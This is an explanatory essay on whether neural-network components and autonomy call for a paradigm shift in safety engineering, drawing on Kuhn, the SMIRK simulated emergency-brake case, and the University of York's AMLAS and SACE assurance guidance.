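# Whether Recent Advances in AI Require a Paradigm Shift in Safety Engineering

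## The basics of safety engineering, autonomy and machine learning

Safety engineering is the discipline of finding the ways a system could cause harm, reducing the risk to a tolerable level and justifying the claim that it is tolerable. Engineers developed it for aircraft, railways, reactors, chemical plants and cars. They could specify in advance how these machines should behave, and a person supervised the machines' decisions. Since the early 2010s, when neural networks became good at recognising objects in images, manufacturers have begun to build such machines with components trained on data, and to let some of them run with no person in control. Safety engineers disagree about whether their discipline can adapt to these changes or needs new foundations, often called a "paradigm shift".

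Suppose an engineer must approve an automatic emergency brake for a car. The brake has to act when a pedestrian is in the way, and it uses a neural network, a computer model whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical parameters, to detect pedestrians in the camera image. If the function were conventional (brake whenever the radar reports an object within a certain distance at a certain speed), the engineer would start from a specification, a statement of what the component must and must not do. Programmers would write code to meet the specification, reviewers would trace each line back to it, and testers would check each clause. This process breaks down early for the network because nobody can write down in terms of pixels what a pedestrian looks like, so reviewers have nothing to check the parameters against. The engineer can still measure how often the network is right on a set of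 images, but must then decide whether that measurement is enough to approve the brake.

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a worked example of this case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. Their braking system, SMIRK, exists only in a driving simulator, and they warn against ever installing it in a real vehicle. A radar tracks objects ahead. When it finds one less than four seconds from collision, the software passes the latest camera image to a trained pedestrian detector. If the detector finds a pedestrian, a second trained model checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules check for impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If both checks pass, the car brakes at full power.

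### Harm, hazard and risk

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft standards, defines the discipline's basic terms. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a "potential source of harm". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values, and safety is freedom from risk above that level. By these definitions, every product carries some risk, and calling a product safe means judging that its remaining risk is tolerable.

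The definitions are less precise than they look. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, examined nearly identical wording in IEC 61508, the general industrial standard for electronic safety systems. He read "hazard" as a state of the system that leads to harm if the surroundings are unfavourable. This reading is more useful because it counts a car with failed brakes as a hazard even on an empty road, where nobody is in the way. He had more trouble with the definition of tolerable risk. When he wrote, more than 5,000 people a year were dying on German roads and people kept driving, so by the definition the roads were safe, as were those in every other country. Engineers can work towards a tolerable level of risk once they have one, but they cannot derive that level from engineering.

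In the ISO/IEC guide, the probability of harm depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, how often the dangerous event occurs, and whether anyone can still avoid or limit the harm. SMIRK shows why the last factor matters. Borg and colleagues identified two hazards, a missed pedestrian and "ghost braking", when the car brakes hard for something that is not a pedestrian. A missed pedestrian is more severe, but the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver cannot counteract it. Without a driver, the missed pedestrian also becomes uncontrollable, even if the detector is unchanged.

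### The steps from hazard analysis to service

Safety engineering follows much the same steps across industries, and the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an American expert committee, gives their usual order. Engineers start with hazard analysis, listing the ways the system could go dangerously wrong, with causes and consequences. In Ladkin's example, an engine that cuts out on starting is a nuisance, while a wheel that comes off at speed is a hazard. Engineers then carry out a risk assessment, estimating how likely and how severe each hazard is, to decide where to focus their effort.

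Next, engineers choose measures against each risk. Under the ISO/IEC guide, they should first change the design to remove or reduce the hazard, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on warnings and instructions, because guards can fail and users may not follow instructions. The chosen measures become safety requirements, which engineers assign to the relevant parts. For example, a requirement that the wheels stay on applies to the hubs and axles.

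SMIRK's top requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues split this into a requirement to identify pedestrians (the "if") and a requirement to reject inputs unlike the training data (the "only if"). They require the detector to be 93% accurate within 80 metres, to miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and to keep false alarms to 0.1% per image. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it may miss a pedestrian in at most one image. Unlike conventional requirements, these allow for errors and limit how often they can occur.

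Design and construction follow, and then two kinds of checking that are easy to confuse. Verification establishes that the engineers built the system correctly, which is to say that it meets its requirements. Validation establishes that they built the right system, one fit for its safety purpose. SMIRK's requirements cover upright pedestrians only. A detector that meets every figure for upright people passes verification; whether that is enough on a road where someone may have fallen is a matter for validation. (Usage varies. Ladkin found software specialists and telecommunications engineers using the two words in opposite senses.)

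Once the system is in service, its operators monitor it for anomalies and wear, and engineers repeat the earlier steps whenever it is modified. In practice, engineers also return to those steps during design, because design decisions can introduce new hazards. For example, the first hazard analysis of a level crossing will include a barrier that stays up as a train approaches. Engineers can identify a severed cable between the train sensors and the processor as a hazard only after a designer has put them in separate places. Ladkin criticised IEC 61508 for presenting hazard analysis as a single early stage when engineers need it at every stage.

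Many industries arrange this work as a V-model, a development process in which each level of requirements has a matching level of checking. Engineers work down the left arm of the V, from requirements for the whole car to requirements for the brake to a specification for each component. They build the components at the bottom, then work up the right arm, testing each component against its specification, the assembled brake against the brake's requirements, and the car against its own. The V-model is meant to expose errors early, because they cost far more to fix late. Ladkin mentions a factor of ten for each stage, as a very crude estimate. With the pedestrian detector, the upper levels of the V stay the same. The trouble is at the lowest level, where, as the National Academies committee observed, a set of training examples replaces the written component specification.

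### Fault trees, failure modes, integrity levels and the safety case

Safety engineers do much of their analysis with two techniques. The first, the fault tree, works from the top down. The analyst writes an unwanted event at the top, such as "the car hits a pedestrian", asks what could cause it, and repeats the question for each answer until only basic failures remain. An OR joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an AND joins causes that must all occur together. For example, SMIRK fails to brake if the radar misses the object OR the detector misses the pedestrian OR the brakes themselves fail. The car hits the pedestrian only if SMIRK fails AND the driver does not react in time.

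The tree can also be used to calculate probabilities. For rare events, probabilities under an OR roughly add up, and under an AND they multiply if the causes are independent. For example, if the automatic brake and the driver each fail in one dangerous encounter out of a hundred, and their failures are independent, both fail in one out of ten thousand. If low sun can dazzle the camera and the driver together, the failures are not independent, and both will fail more often than this calculation predicts.

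In failure mode and effects analysis, the analyst instead starts with each component, lists the ways it can fail, and traces each failure up to its effect on the whole system. A cable can fail in only a few ways. In *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024), McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, safety researchers at the University of York, keep this analysis for learned components and add misclassified and overlooked objects to the list of failures. The effect of an overlooked pedestrian on the system is fairly easy to trace, but the cause within the network is harder to find because no part of it has broken.

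The more risk a safety function must remove, the more dependable it has to be. IEC 61508 grades this dependability with safety integrity levels from 1 to 4. For functions that operate continuously, each level covers a tenfold range of dangerous failures per hour. Level 4, the highest, means a rate of at least 10⁻⁹ and less than 10⁻⁸, or less than one dangerous failure in a hundred million hours. The National Academies committee gives the examples of traffic lights, which might need level 1, and an airliner's electronic flight controls, which might need level 4. Higher levels require more redundancy, more rigorous testing and tighter design constraints. Ladkin reports Martyn Thomas's objection that the standard offers no guidance on building a function that may fail once in ten thousand hours, however critical it is, because that rate falls below level 1. Car makers use a related scale, from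 A to D, defined in ISO 26262. SMIRK's targets are error rates per image or per pedestrian, and converting them into failures per hour requires knowing how often pedestrians appear and whether the errors come in clusters.

The results of all this work go into a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers call this setting the operational domain, the set of conditions in which the system is designed to work safely. Borg and colleagues made theirs as small as they could: a single-lane rural road with clear markings, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian moving in a straight line at a constant speed, clear daylight with the sun overhead, and clean sensors. Even so, the case for the learned component alone ran to 34 items of argument and evidence, and it does not cover two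 pedestrians or driving at dusk.

### Training, test data and distribution shift

A pedestrian detector gets its behaviour from labelled examples. Each example is an image x together with a label y, which records whether a pedestrian is present and where. The network computes an output f(x; θ) from the image and its parameters θ. A loss function ℓ scores how far the output is from the label, and training is the search for parameters that make the average loss over the n examples small:

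L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

For deciding whether a pedestrian is present, a common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer. If the image shows a pedestrian, the loss is about 0.1 when the network puts the probability of a pedestrian at 0.9, and about 2.3 when it puts it at 0.1. The training algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters, calculated to lower the average loss, without anyone stating what a pedestrian is.

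The average loss can be very low on the training images and much higher on others. As the National Academies committee notes, even zero loss in training would not guarantee good results on new images. Developers therefore estimate the error rate from test data, which are images not used in training. SMIRK's designers kept three separate sets, one for development, one for the developers' own tests and one for independent verification. Borg and colleagues ran each of the simulator's eight human figures through 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances, 4,928 in all. The development set contained three of the figures, all adults. The child and the construction worker appeared only in the verification set, so they tested whether SMIRK could detect people unlike those in training.

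Test results apply to conditions like those in the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The National Academies committee traces it to three causes, which the pedestrian detector can illustrate. First, the training images may cover part of the operational domain badly, such as pedestrians half hidden by a hedge. Second, the training images may come from a simulator, and images of real clothes from real cameras look different. Third, some cases may be more common in use than in training. Training tends to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones, so a detector trained on few images of children will make more errors on the road past a school.

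SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images partly addresses this problem. It suppresses braking when the image looks unlike the training data, which protects against ghost braking. But it may also suppress braking for a real pedestrian whose appearance is unfamiliar, leaving the driver as the remaining protection.

### Autonomy without learning, and learning without autonomy

SMIRK is a driver-assistance system, so it has a driver to fall back on. Its detector is trained using machine learning, but the system is not autonomous. McDermid and colleagues first define an autonomous system as one that can operate independently of human control. They then narrow the definition to fit the newer systems that concern them, which work in settings that are complex, changing or only partly observable, towards goals that people can define only in part or leave implicit. "Drive from York to London" is such a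 goal. It doesn't specify, for example, what to do about a flooded lane or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. A human driver makes those decisions, but the designer of an autonomous car has to leave them to the car.

Autonomy can also exist without learning. Driverless trains on London's Docklands Light Railway meet only the first part of the definition of autonomy, because they run on protected tracks under a signalling system. A self-driving taxi in city traffic usually combines autonomy and learning, since it uses trained networks to perceive the street and has no driver to correct them.

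The distinction between machine learning and autonomy affects what an engineer has to prove. Machine learning weakens the specification, which also weakens the checks that depend on it, while autonomy removes the person who used to catch the errors those checks missed. McDermid and colleagues consider the most fundamental challenge to be decision-making by a machine that lacks human understanding of its surroundings. They consider machine learning a secondary but very important challenge.

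Some engineers would keep the established methods and extend them where autonomy and learning require it. Others hold that machine learning breaks the method, because the V-model checks each component against a specification, and a learned component has training examples instead. Still others argue that safety engineering needed a new model before AI arrived, because accidents in complex systems can come from interactions among parts that all work as specified.

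## What Kuhn meant by a paradigm and whether it fits engineering

The phrase "paradigm shift" comes from the history of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) argued that scientists usually work within a shared way of doing research and occasionally abandon it for a different one. People now use the phrase more broadly, for almost any large change. Kuhn had physics, chemistry and astronomy in mind, so his account may not apply to engineering.

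### Normal science and its model solutions

In 1958 Kuhn, a physicist turned historian, began a year among social scientists and noticed how openly they disagreed about which problems and methods were legitimate. Physicists and chemists rarely argued about such things, although he doubted that they had firmer answers. He concluded that they shared "paradigms", past achievements that for a time supply "model problems and solutions to a community of practitioners". Newton's *Principia*, for example, set out laws of motion and showed how to apply them to important problems, so later physicists could copy the approach.

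Kuhn called this kind of research "normal science" and compared it to solving puzzles. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains, someone doing a crossword expects it to have a solution, knows roughly what methods will work, and blames failure on their own lack of skill. Normal scientists treat their problems the same way. They do not test their basic theories, and they ignore or explain away results that do not fit. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a single reproducible contrary result should be enough to reject a theory. Kuhn thought that scientists make progress because they do not give up theories so easily, since people who keep arguing about fundamentals have little time for detailed work.

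Students learn much of a science from the model solutions, which Kuhn later called exemplars. Physics students learn that force equals mass times acceleration, f = ma, but they have to adapt the formula to each kind of problem. For a falling body it becomes mg = m·d²s/dt², and for a simple pendulum mg sin θ = −ml·d²θ/dt². Students often report that they understood a chapter perfectly but could not solve the problems at the end. Kuhn observed that the difficulty usually goes away when they see a new problem as similar to one they have already solved.

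Kuhn found the same process in the history of mechanics. Galileo discovered that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to the same height on another, and he learned to see a pendulum in the same way. Huygens then treated a solid pendulum as a collection of Galileo's simple ones, and Daniel Bernoulli calculated the speed of water flowing out of a tank by treating it like Huygens's pendulum. All three cases follow one law, "Actual descent equals potential ascent," but someone who had never worked through the cases would not know how to apply it.

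### Anomaly, crisis and revolution

Scientists sometimes get results that they cannot explain away, which Kuhn called anomalies. The serious ones undermine work that other research depends on, for example by casting doubt on a common instrument. If many scientists lose confidence in the paradigm, the field is in crisis, and some of them look for a replacement. A revolution happens when the community adopts one. The new paradigm has to solve most of the problems that caused the crisis and keep most of the old one's problem-solving power, although some earlier explanations may be lost.

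In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn wrote that a crisis can come from outside a field, when its members have to absorb an instrument or a theory from another specialty, such as the electron microscope or Maxwell's laws. Machine learning also reached safety engineering from outside. Kuhn added that a revolution can be small, perhaps involving fewer than twenty-five people. The specialists who approve pedestrian detectors could therefore go through a revolution while the engineers responsible for wheel hubs carry on as before. For this reason, Kuhn wanted any study of a paradigm to start by identifying the group that holds it.

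His most disputed claim is that successive paradigms are "incommensurable", a term from geometry. No unit of length measures both the side and the diagonal of a square exactly, though anyone can see which is longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates three versions of the claim:

- **Standards differ.** Many of Newton's contemporaries thought his theory of gravity poor because it gave no mechanism by which one body pulls another. Once physicists had accepted it, they counted it in favour of Coulomb's law of electrical attraction that its equation looked like Newton's.
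- **Observations differ.** Where Galileo saw a pendulum repeating its motion, a follower of Aristotle saw a heavy body falling slowly because something held it back.
- **Meanings differ.** Newton's "mass" is always conserved, while Einstein's can turn into energy.

### The objections and Kuhn's replies

Margaret Masterman, a sympathetic reader, counted at least twenty-two ways Kuhn used the word "paradigm" in his book. Kuhn blamed most of them on inconsistent style but admitted that two different meanings remained. In the wide sense, a paradigm is everything a scientific community shares, including its laws, its favourite analogies and its values. He renamed this the "disciplinary matrix". In the narrow sense, a paradigm is an exemplar, or model. Kindi writes in *Kuhn's Paradigms* that Kuhn came to regret stretching the word from models to "the whole bloody tradition".

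Safety engineering could undergo a paradigm shift in the narrow sense without undergoing one in the broad sense. The community could adopt new worked examples, such as an approved pedestrian detector, and keep its definitions of risk and its values.

Critics also accused Kuhn of relativism. They argued that if each side in a revolution judges by its own standards, scientists have no rational way to choose between theories. Kuhn replied that neither side can prove its case, because the two disagree about the premises, but that scientists can still have good reasons for their choice. Both sides value accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, but may weigh them differently. Einstein found the inconsistencies of early quantum theory intolerable, while Bohr expected to resolve them by ordinary work. Kuhn thought such differences were useful. Research would stop if every scientist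 treated every anomaly as a crisis, and it would never change direction if nobody treated any anomaly as one. So disagreement among safety engineers about machine learning is weak evidence that a revolution is under way, since the same disagreement would arise over an anomaly that someone later resolves by ordinary work.

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin made a criticism that is harder to answer. He argued that scientists revise basic ideas far more often, and less dramatically, than Kuhn's division into normal and revolutionary periods allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the discovery of the structure of DNA transformed biology without a preceding crisis. If Toulmin is right, extending a method and replacing it are two ends of a scale, and many changes in safety engineering will fall between them.

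### Why the account may not carry over to engineering

Kuhn said in his preface that he had left out the role of technological advance, apart from brief asides. His account was about how scientists come to explain nature. People judge engineering by whether its products work, which changes what counts as an anomaly.

In *Engineering and Software Engineering*, the software engineer Michael Jackson uses a pendulum clock to explain how engineering differs from science. He points out that a scientist tries to find a law that holds generally, and removes everything irrelevant from the experiment. An engineer builds something for a particular purpose in a restricted setting, and has to accept that setting as it is. Nobody considers clockmaking refuted because a pendulum clock does not work on a ship at sea. But when owners noticed that early clocks ran fast in winter and slow in summer, clockmakers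 could not tell them to use the clocks for half the year, so they developed a pendulum that compensates for temperature. An engineering failure is thus an anomaly only if it occurs within the setting for which engineers claim that their method works.

Old and new methods can also coexist in engineering. Kuhn thought two paradigms rarely coexist in a mature science because they give conflicting accounts of the same things. Engineers face this conflict less often. In a system like SMIRK, they can review the conventional code and judge the detector by its errors on test images.

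Kuhn compared scientific revolutions with political ones, in which the parties recognise no higher institution that could settle their dispute and have to rely on persuasion. Safety engineers, by contrast, have regulators and standards committees that can decide what evidence a manufacturer must provide. The decision may be wrong, and engineers may go on disputing it, but practice can change before the profession agrees.

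The last difference is that the subject of safety engineering changes, because it consists of whatever machines people are building. The planets were the same before and after Copernicus's successors adopted a new astronomy. Kuhn doubted that the social sciences could sustain long periods of normal science, partly because societies keep changing and call for new interpretations. Safety engineering has some of this problem. New machines may require new methods even if the old methods were never wrong about the old machines.

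### Normal and radical design

Edward Constant, a historian who studied the invention of the jet engine, is one of several writers who have adapted Kuhn's ideas to technology. He called the gradual improvement of an accepted type of machine "normal technology" and described how engineers can abandon such a type before it fails. In the 1920s, piston engines with propellers were still improving, but aerodynamic theory suggested that aircraft could fly at speeds where propellers would become inefficient. Constant called this a "presumptive anomaly" because the failure was only predicted.

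The idea applies to safety methods too. Suppose a calculation showed that no affordable amount of test driving could establish the failure rate a regulator requires. This would be a presumptive anomaly for approval by testing, even if no car had crashed. Safety engineers have good reason to take such arguments seriously, because the alternative is to wait for accidents.

The economist Giovanni Dosi wrote of "technological paradigms", shared patterns for solving selected technical problems. He wanted to explain why engineers pursue some directions and neglect others, and he held that economic forces help select among them. His concept is therefore more useful for asking why manufacturers chose neural networks than for asking how anyone can show that a network is safe.

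Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer and historian, applied the distinction between normal and radical to design. In normal design, as Jackson quotes him, the engineer knows from the start how the device works and what its usual features are, and can expect a device designed along those lines to do its job. Before the jet, the designer of an aircraft engine took a petrol-fuelled four-stroke piston engine for granted and tried to make it lighter or more powerful. In radical design, the engineer has never seen such a device and can't assume it will work.

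Karl Benz's first car, patented in 1886, was a radical design. It had three wheels, probably because Benz did not know how to steer two front wheels, which have to turn through different angles. A carriage builder had patented the solution some seventy years earlier, and Benz rediscovered it about five years after his first car. According to Jackson, however, cars became objects of normal design only in the 1920s.

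By that loose analogy, it is early to expect normal designs for systems that depend on neural networks, which became good at recognising objects only around 2012. The analogy also holds only if designs stay similar for long enough for engineers to gain experience with them, a condition that the sociologist John Downer stresses in his work on airliners.

Another of Vincenti's cases shows that engineers may eventually be able to write a requirement that they cannot write today. By about 1918 pilots were asking for aircraft that were stable, responsive and pleasant to fly, but nobody knew how to define these qualities in measurable terms. Researchers, designers and pilots had worked out the main answers by about 1940, although only for the standard layout with a single straight wing and a tail at the rear. Specifying a pedestrian for a detector is probably harder, because the researchers on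 flying qualities were describing a few properties of one familiar design, while a pedestrian can appear in an image in an enormous number of ways.

Jackson writes about conventional software, which he thinks mostly lacks normal designs. His main example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software errors gave several patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Investigators could refer to the machine's physical parts by standard names, such as the turntable and the flattener, but the software parts had none, so they had to use the names of individual routines in the code. With no standard design to refer to, they could make only general recommendations, on matters such as documentation and testing. Jackson reports very similar accidents with newer machines nearly twenty-five years later. He contrasts this with the Tacoma Narrows bridge, which wind destroyed in 1940. Engineering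 students still watch the film of its collapse, and designers of suspension bridges learned a specific lesson about the effect of wind on a narrow, shallow roadway.

If Jackson is right, part of the trouble with learned components is older than machine learning, because safety engineers were already approving software for which no normal design existed. His remedy, though, is specialisation and patience within the existing idea of engineering, and it involves no new concept of safety.

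A radical product also does not require a radical safety method. Vincenti and Constant wrote about changes in what engineers build, whereas the dispute over machine learning is about how engineers show that it is safe. Engineers could in principle keep the same form of hazard analysis for a completely new machine, or adopt a new form for an old one.

### Paradigms in safety research

By the late 1990s, safety researchers were applying Kuhn's vocabulary to their own field. They used "safety paradigm" in Kuhn's wide sense, to mean the dominant set of concepts and methods. The paradigm was coherent and effective, but it dealt poorly with how organisations behave and with what operators contribute to safety from day to day, so they proposed rebuilding it to include these factors. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has also called for new paradigms, for reasons that predate modern machine learning.

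Safety research has probably not had a single paradigm to replace. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, describes three schools that study how organisations avoid or cause accidents, with largely separate research communities. The schools disagree about matters as basic as the value of backup parts. Researchers on "high reliability organisations" recommend backups, because one part or person can take over from another. Supporters of "normal accident theory", who consider accidents inevitable in some complex systems, are more wary. The space shuttle *Challenger* had a second O-ring behind the first in its booster joint, but both depended on the weather, and both failed. Haavik finds that the debates between the schools have persisted for years with little progress.

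Kuhn held that rival schools are rare in a mature science and that, when they do arise, one usually wins quickly. By this measure, research on organisations and safety has not reached normal science, though the practice of safety engineering is much closer. Engineers in different industries learn the same kinds of fault tree and organise their work around similar standards, and most can do so without taking a position on whether accidents are inevitable.

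Some researchers in AI alignment, which seeks to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, describe their field as "pre-paradigmatic". In 2022 they could cite several competing research programmes, a lack of agreement on basic concepts, and a shortage of the journals and university courses that an established discipline has. Others object that alignment, like engineering, aims to produce something that works, and that settling on a paradigm too early could narrow the problem in the wrong way.

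Kuhn's postscript also complicates the label, because he decided that even the competing schools of an immature science have paradigms, but not the kind that makes steady puzzle-solving possible. On either description, alignment research has not yet produced a finished replacement for safety engineers' methods. This matters for anyone who expects alignment to bring about a revolution in safety engineering, because Kuhn thought that scientists give up a paradigm only when they have another to adopt.

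### Two paradigms or two professions

The National Academies committee came close to Kuhn's language in what it called its most important finding, that machine learning researchers and safety engineers have "different methods, standards, and cultures that must be reconciled" before machine learning can deliver its benefits in safety-critical systems. It found very little contact between the two communities. To the committee, machine learning researchers appeared ready to enter safety-critical fields without examining the risks carefully. They also tend to look for solutions that work in many environments, while a safety engineer wants to know the limits of the one environment where a system will operate.

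This could be incommensurability, and the two fields' vocabulary gives that reading some support. In safety engineering, validation means establishing that a system is fit for its purpose, while in machine learning "validation data" usually means examples that developers use to compare versions of a model during development. The committee compared the 5% error rate that researchers consider excellent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ expected of critical subsystems. The gap is large, but, as with SMIRK's targets, the first rate is measured per image and the second per hour.

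But misunderstandings like these are common between professions. Nobody called for a paradigm shift over the opposite uses of "verification" and "validation" that Ladkin found. Kuhn expected communication between scientific communities to be difficult because they attend to different matters. The committee recommends joint conferences, joint work on standards and a shared research programme, which are remedies suited to ordinary misunderstandings. It cites as a precedent the American effort, begun around 2000, to bring computing together with the engineering of physical systems.

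According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn came to think late in life that incommensurability also separates specialties that exist at the same time, as each develops its own way of classifying things. So even if machine learning researchers and safety engineers are incommensurable in some respects, that would not mean one group's paradigm must replace the other's. They might remain in neighbouring specialties and have trouble understanding each other. The committee's finding is good evidence of a divide, but it does not show that safety engineering is in crisis.

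### Four tests for a paradigm shift

Kuhn proposed no tests for engineers. The four that follow are an interpretation of his account, adapted to safety engineering.

**Do accepted methods fail on problems they claim to solve?** A failure counts as an anomaly only if it occurs on a problem that the field's methods claim to solve. The National Academies committee notes that many safety standards do not directly consider machine learning, and that some forbid certain uses of it. A standard that excludes learned components is limited in scope, and that limit is not an anomaly. An anomaly occurs when engineers follow a method that claims to cover a learned component and either cannot complete it or get an unsafe result. Following Constant, a sound theoretical argument that they will fail should also count. Such anomalies would establish at most a crisis, because engineers may still find a solution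 by ordinary means.

**Are the standards of evidence replaced, or only supplemented?** Physicists after Newton stopped demanding a mechanism for gravity. Safety engineering would undergo a comparable change if regulators stopped asking how a component's design meets its specification and accepted measured performance instead. If they ask for test statistics but still reject systems that lack the usual evidence, they have only supplemented the old standard. This is probably the most important of the four tests for safety engineering, because the purpose of the practice is to justify claims of safety.

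**Are the model solutions taught to newcomers replaced?** They would be if students learned from examples that don't use fault trees, rather than from an extra chapter on neural networks after the fault trees. Kuhn expected a revolution to change the textbooks, and suggested that a shift in the works researchers cite might indicate one. Researchers could measure both changes in safety engineering. The published safety case for SMIRK is a worked example that could become a model solution, and its argument from requirements and evidence takes a conventional form.

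**Do the two sides mean different things by the same key terms?** For Kuhn, the deeper sign of a revolution was a change in which things are classed together, as when Copernicus's followers began to class the Earth with the planets. Different definitions alone are not enough, since people can easily agree on definitions. In safety engineering, the best candidate for such a change is "failure". IEC 61508 separates random hardware failures, which engineers describe with rates, from systematic failures, which come from design mistakes and which engineers try to prevent by careful development. When a pedestrian detector overlooks someone, nothing has worn out, so the failure looks systematic. Yet engineers describe such errors with a rate, and even a faultless development process would leave some. If engineers can place these errors in an existing class or add a new one, the old vocabulary survives.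 If they have to redraw the classes for other components as well, the change is closer to what Kuhn meant by a revolution.

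## The view that established methods should be kept and extended

McDermid and colleagues at the University of York make the fullest case for extending safety engineering. They argue that the discipline's principles still hold for autonomous systems, but that engineers need additional methods wherever machines take over perception and decisions from people. One of the existing principles is to look for single points of failure, parts that can cause an accident by failing on their own. A car that relies on one camera to see pedestrians has a single point of failure, whether programmers wrote the camera's software or a training algorithm produced it. In both cases, the remedy is to add a sensor that fails in different conditions.

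Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, add that engineers can judge the safety of a learned component only within a particular system and setting. A detector that misses one pedestrian in a hundred may be good enough for a car with an attentive driver but far too poor for a car without one. Engineers therefore still need hazard analysis and risk assessment to determine how well the detector must perform. This is probably York's best argument, because it holds even if the network itself needs completely new checks.

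York's position also draws on history. McDermid (2025), in *AI Safety and Security*, dates safety engineering to the 1950s and notes that it has since responded to many changes in technology, including the gradual use of software to control dangerous processes. This precedent is less reassuring if Jackson is right that most software still lacks normal designs, because the discipline may have adopted software without fully mastering it.

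McDermid and Daffey (2018), in *Safety of Artificial Intelligence and its role in Autonomy*, wrote that AI challenges classical safety "processes and principles". By 2024, McDermid and colleagues were saying that the principles still hold but the methods need supplementing. The two statements are compatible, since a principle can survive a challenge, but the later one commits the York group more firmly to keeping established principles.

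### A system that senses, understands, decides and acts

McDermid and colleagues describe an autonomous system as repeating four steps: sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. The system senses its surroundings, as when a barometer measures air pressure. It then works out more abstract properties, such as altitude, which it can calculate from the pressure after correcting for temperature and weather. The measured and calculated properties together form its world model. Finally, the system decides what to do and acts, which changes its situation. Engineers can build the understanding and deciding steps from conventional components, learned ones or a mixture.

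The model separates errors in a system's world model from errors in its decisions. Suppose a delivery drone is flying at 60 metres and must not go below 40. If its software fails to correct for an area of low pressure, it may calculate a height of 100 metres and descend by 50. That decision would have been reasonable at 100 metres, so the error is in the world model. Now suppose the software calculates the height exactly but takes a short cut that dips below 40 metres. This error is in the decision, and correcting for low pressure would not prevent it.

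York has developed a companion analysis for each. For errors in the world model, analysts use SAUS, a modified hazard and operability study. In the established form of that study, they take each function and ask how its result could deviate from what the designers intended. SAUS adds deviations caused by sensor limits, such as in poor visibility, and by the typical mistakes of learned models. For bad decisions, analysts use SADA, in which they assume a perfect world model and look for decisions that would still be undesirable. Each analysis produces safety requirements for its half of the system.

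SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake, fits the model easily. The radar and camera do the sensing, the pedestrian detector does the understanding, a short set of rules does the deciding, and the brakes do the acting. But SMIRK's only decision is whether to brake at full power, so it is a much harder test of York's approach to perception than of its approach to decision-making. McDermid and colleagues consider decision-making the more fundamental challenge.

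The separation is hard to maintain when a single network does everything. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) examines vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into driving actions. Such a model may have no distinct world model for an engineer to inspect, which makes it hard to tell whether a wrong turn came from misreading the street or from choosing badly.

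Yu and colleagues, who are not part of the York group, consider existing ways of building safety cases unsuitable for these cars because passengers' instructions create new hazards, as when someone tells the car to reverse while a pedestrian is behind it. They still extend existing methods, adding a list of safe instructions and their expected outcomes to the usual automotive hazard analysis. They also write two new argument templates, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones.

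### The eight phases of the system-level process

Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) describe York's process for a whole autonomous system in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. They assume that a manufacturer already has a conventional safety process and cover only what autonomy changes or adds. In each phase, engineers collect evidence and use it to fill in a template for part of the safety case. The templates are diagrams that connect each claim to the claims and evidence that support it.

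**Operating context** comes first and extends the description of intended use that any hazard analysis starts with. Engineers define what the system will do by itself, its operational domain and the scenarios it will meet. McDermid and colleagues point out that the same humanoid robot has different hazards in a retirement home and in a factory. The new part is an argument, backed by evidence, that the definition is complete, because an autonomous car has no driver to handle situations the designers forgot.

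In the second phase, **hazardous scenarios**, engineers extend the hazard analysis. Many hazards of a self-driving taxi exist only in particular circumstances, so engineers go through the scenarios one at a time and examine the decisions the taxi could make in each. They must then argue that they have considered enough scenarios, which is difficult for a taxi that drives on public roads.

The third phase produces a **safe operating concept**, a description of how the system will stay safe in ordinary operation, in difficult conditions and after failures. This extends the conventional practice of choosing measures against each risk. Much of the content is new because it covers decisions that designers could previously leave to the operator, such as what to do in a sudden rainstorm or when an ambulance approaches. McDermid and colleagues cite a driverless car crash in San Francisco in August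 2023 as a sign that autonomous cars do not always give way to emergency services.

The fourth and fifth phases, safety requirements and design, change the least. Engineers turn the operating concept into requirements for the whole vehicle and then for its subsystems, checking that each lower requirement preserves the intent of the one above. They then apply the conventional process to conventional components and AMLAS to learned ones.

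The sixth phase, **hazardous failures**, extends failure mode and effects analysis to the mistakes of learned components. Analysts may have to revise the safe operating concept because of what they find.

The largest addition is the seventh phase, "operation out of context". Conventional engineers can often rely on a person to take over when a machine reaches its limits. Under SACE, engineers must show that the system detects the edge of its operational domain, leaves it safely, and follows a minimum-risk strategy once outside. For a taxi caught in fog, this could mean slowing down and stopping in a safe place. McDermid and colleagues suspect that cars with shared control may be riskier than fully autonomous ones, because people find it hard to supervise a machine and to take over from it. They therefore prefer to analyse the risk of each division of work between person and machine, and doubt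 the value of grading cars by "levels" of autonomy.

The last phase is verification, in which engineers use familiar methods, such as simulation and tests of particular scenarios, and extend them where learned components require it. York revised this phase in July 2026, four years after the first issue of SACE, with new descriptions of the documents engineers must produce and a new argument template. The other phases changed little.

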